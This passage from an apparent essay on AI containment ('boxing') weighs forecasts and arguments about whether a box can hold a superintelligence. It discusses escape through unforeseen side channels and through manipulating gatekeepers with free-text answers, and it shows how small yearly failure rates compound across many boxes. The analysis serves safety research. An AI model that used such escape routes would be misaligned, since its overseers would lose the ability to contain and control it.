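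The forecasting site Metaculus asked when an AI would first gain unauthorised access to systems outside its designated environment (*When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems*, 2025). In one snapshot, 14 forecasters had a median date of July 2028 and gave a 25% chance of it happening by the end of January 2027. With 16 forecasters, the Metaculus estimate was November 2028.

If the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 meets the question's terms, it happened about two years before the earlier median and six months before the date by which forecasters gave such an event a 25% chance. That would be some evidence that they trusted sandboxes too much, but it is only one event, and they hadn't ruled it out.

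### The premises that divide the two cases

Both sides accept that some boxes can contain an AI. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that buried computers are safe, and Arbital makes an exception for the provability oracle. That exception and Moon and Varshney's proof both rely on people being able to check every option when the options are few and exact. Moon and Varshney don't claim to stop an AI from manipulating people.

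People disagree about whether anyone can know that a physical box has no channels beyond those in its design. The missing-channel argument will persuade someone who thinks a simple sealed machine has few usable connections to the world, but not someone who expects every machine to have openings that only a smarter mind could see. People also disagree about how much valuable work an AI can do through a narrow output. The objection that a safe box is useless is strong if only new technology and open-ended advice count as valuable, but much weaker if proofs and other checkable answers are enough.

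Much of the remaining distance comes from the questions the two sides have in mind.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | Keeps improving | Stays fixed while in the box |
| Its output | Inventions and advice | Choices from a short list, or checkable answers |
| The period | Indefinite | One limited job |
| Success | No release and no serious harm through answers | No effect outside the authorised channel |
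| Number of boxes | Every one that anybody builds | One |

The last row matters because a boxed superintelligence is unlikely to remain the only superintelligence. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) notes that building a single oracle would be evidence that others could exist. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that companies will box their systems at all, because they gain so much by connecting them to the internet. That is a strong reason to worry about AI, but it doesn't lower the chance that a particular box will hold if somebody uses it.

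Suppose a box has a constant 0.5% chance of failing each year. It has a 99.5% chance of lasting one year and about a 61% chance of lasting a century. With 20 such boxes that fail independently, the chance that all of them last a century is about one in 23,000. An engineer responsible for one box for a year and a critic worried about all 20 for a century could agree on the 0.5% and still estimate the chance of successful containment at close to 100% and close to zero, respectively.

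Agreeing on the period and the number of boxes would not remove all of the disagreement. A high estimate is hardest to defend for a single superintelligence that writes free text for people to read and act on, even for just one year. The missing-channel argument gives little support there, because the text is a wide channel that the designers left open on purpose. The high estimate then has to rest on limits to prediction, on the gatekeepers, and on the AI having no wish to leave.
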